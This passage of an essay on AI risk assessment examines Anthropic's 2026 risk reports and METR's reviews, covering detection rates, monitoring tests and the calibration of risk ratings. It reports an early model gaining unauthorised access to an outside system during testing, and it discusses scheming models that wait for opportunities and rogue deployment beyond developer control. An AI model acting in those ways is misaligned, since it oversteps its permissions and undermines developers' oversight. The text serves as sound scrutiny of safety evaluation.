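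Those missed behaviours resemble accidental positive controls, because METR knew they were real and each one tested whether the assessment would find it. They can't provide a detection rate without a count of the behaviours the assessment did catch, and minor lapses may be easier or harder to detect than dangerous ones. Anthropic could calculate a rate by taking every misaligned behaviour that later came to light and recording how many the assessment had already identified.

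METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. No such record exists before a launch, so a pre-launch assessment can't rely on one. A few weeks without incidents is also weak evidence about a model that might be waiting for a better opportunity.

A clean record also depends on somebody noticing incidents. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a test in January, before the public release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed this case because it left out some transcripts of runs with internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts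 and found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding four out of four known cases gives an estimated detection rate of 83% by Laplace's rule. That estimate is probably too high if Anthropic designed the scan with those four cases in mind, but reporting the four successes is much more useful than saying only that the search found nothing new.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of automated research and development. Anthropic had judged that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this judgement, and found significant problems with the rigour of the argument.

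A reviewer can consistently agree with a risk rating while rejecting part of the argument for it. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, but puts the risk at only 0.1% even if it does, perhaps because the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The possible flaw then adds 0.05 percentage points to the overall risk. A reader who accepts the 50% but puts the risk in that case at 2% would add a full percentage point. METR's agreement with the rating therefore depends on its view of what would happen if the argument failed, and readers need to know that view to judge whether they should agree too.

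### Reviews of the August report

A review's value also depends on what the reviewers could see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes METR as questioning the risk report's methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

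A review based only on a developer's report can find errors in the reasoning but is unlikely to find facts that the developer doesn't know or has left out, so it reduces doubt about the argument much more than doubt about the evidence.

METR had far more access when it examined the risks from automated research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

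Anthropic also had Claude review the August assessment of misalignment. According to thezvi, Claude raised the concern that Anthropic knows in advance what it will measure, which may influence how it trains its models. A model can usefully criticize an argument, but its approval is weak evidence about whether models like it are hiding something.

His own reaction shows a different way to learn from a risk report. He assumed that Anthropic would present its best arguments, expected them to be stronger than they were, and became modestly less confident that the risk was low. This reasoning is valid if his expectations were fair. A reader who expects a weak argument and gets an average one should become more confident that the risk is low.

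### Other developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The report focuses on rogue deployment, in which AI agents run without the developer's control. Because one outside organisation assessed several companies, the results are easier to compare than ratings that each company words for itself.

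Companies' documents differ in how much they cover. Redwood Research found that Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 3.1 had no substantive analysis of the risk of losing control, although the company acknowledged some related concerns. In *AI #190*, thezvi described the safety report Google released with its later model, Gemini 4 Argon, as "robust".

The UK AI Security Institute, which contributes evidence from its own tests, reported an incident involving Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the August report, and it mentioned this in its argument that known misalignment would do little harm. Nuclear analysts would class the unreviewed transcripts as a known omission.

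### Ratings in words and in numbers

The August report covers most of the subjects in the risk formula, but in a form that nobody can put into a calculation.

| Term in the running example | Closest equivalent in Anthropic's reports |
|---|---|
| s, the probability of scheming | Severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" |
| m, the best success rate measured | Results of separate tests of sabotage and monitoring |
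| u, the probability that the evaluation is incomplete | Harm through unlisted pathways is low, plus a list of limitations |
| h, the success rate if it is incomplete | No rating for the harm from pervasive misalignment |

Anthropic publishes numbers about individual safeguards. The August report includes test results for Anthropic's monitoring and says that a member of METR's staff found several new weaknesses in it, none as serious as those Anthropic already knew about. One person's search can't show how often such a search would find a worse weakness if there were one, but a test with planted weaknesses could.

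Numbers have made one disagreement between Anthropic and METR much clearer. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research is a doubling in the pace of progress because of AI. METR estimated in November that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, describes these results. The range includes a doubling, so it is easy to see why METR judged that the July models had "plausibly" crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had defined the threshold as a "dramatic" acceleration, the two organisations might have been arguing about what "dramatic" meant.

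In the same study, some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk did not appear in the public version, so readers can see the estimate and its range but can't check all of the reasoning. Companies can also change their numerical thresholds. Anthropic changed the wording of two in its August report, and thezvi expects that developers would often revise a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless.

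Developers have good reasons for withholding a figure. Balesni and colleagues expected numerical estimates of scheming risk to be badly calibrated, and a precise percentage can make a guess seem more reliable than it is. Anthropic says the probabilities for automated research are difficult to assess and that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood.

When staff disagree about a risk, that is a reason to publish the spread of their estimates. Suppose five members of staff put a risk at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%. Their median is 1% and their mean is 2.9%, and the highest estimate accounts for more than two thirds of the mean. "Low" might be a fair summary of the median, but a reader who saw all five figures would want to know what the person who said 10% had noticed.

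Defining the ratings would be a smaller step. Anthropic could say that "very low" means a probability of catastrophe below 0.1% over a stated period, and "low" means between 0.1% and 1%. Its staff could still choose a category by judgement, but they would have to check that the ratings for individual risks were consistent with the overall rating. Three risks of 0.05% would each be "very low", but the chance that at least one occurred could be as high as 0.15%, which is "low". In the running example, the developer who trusted the evaluation completely would put the risk at 0.1%, the bottom of the "low" range, while the developer who allowed for a missed attack would put it at 1.1% and need a higher category.
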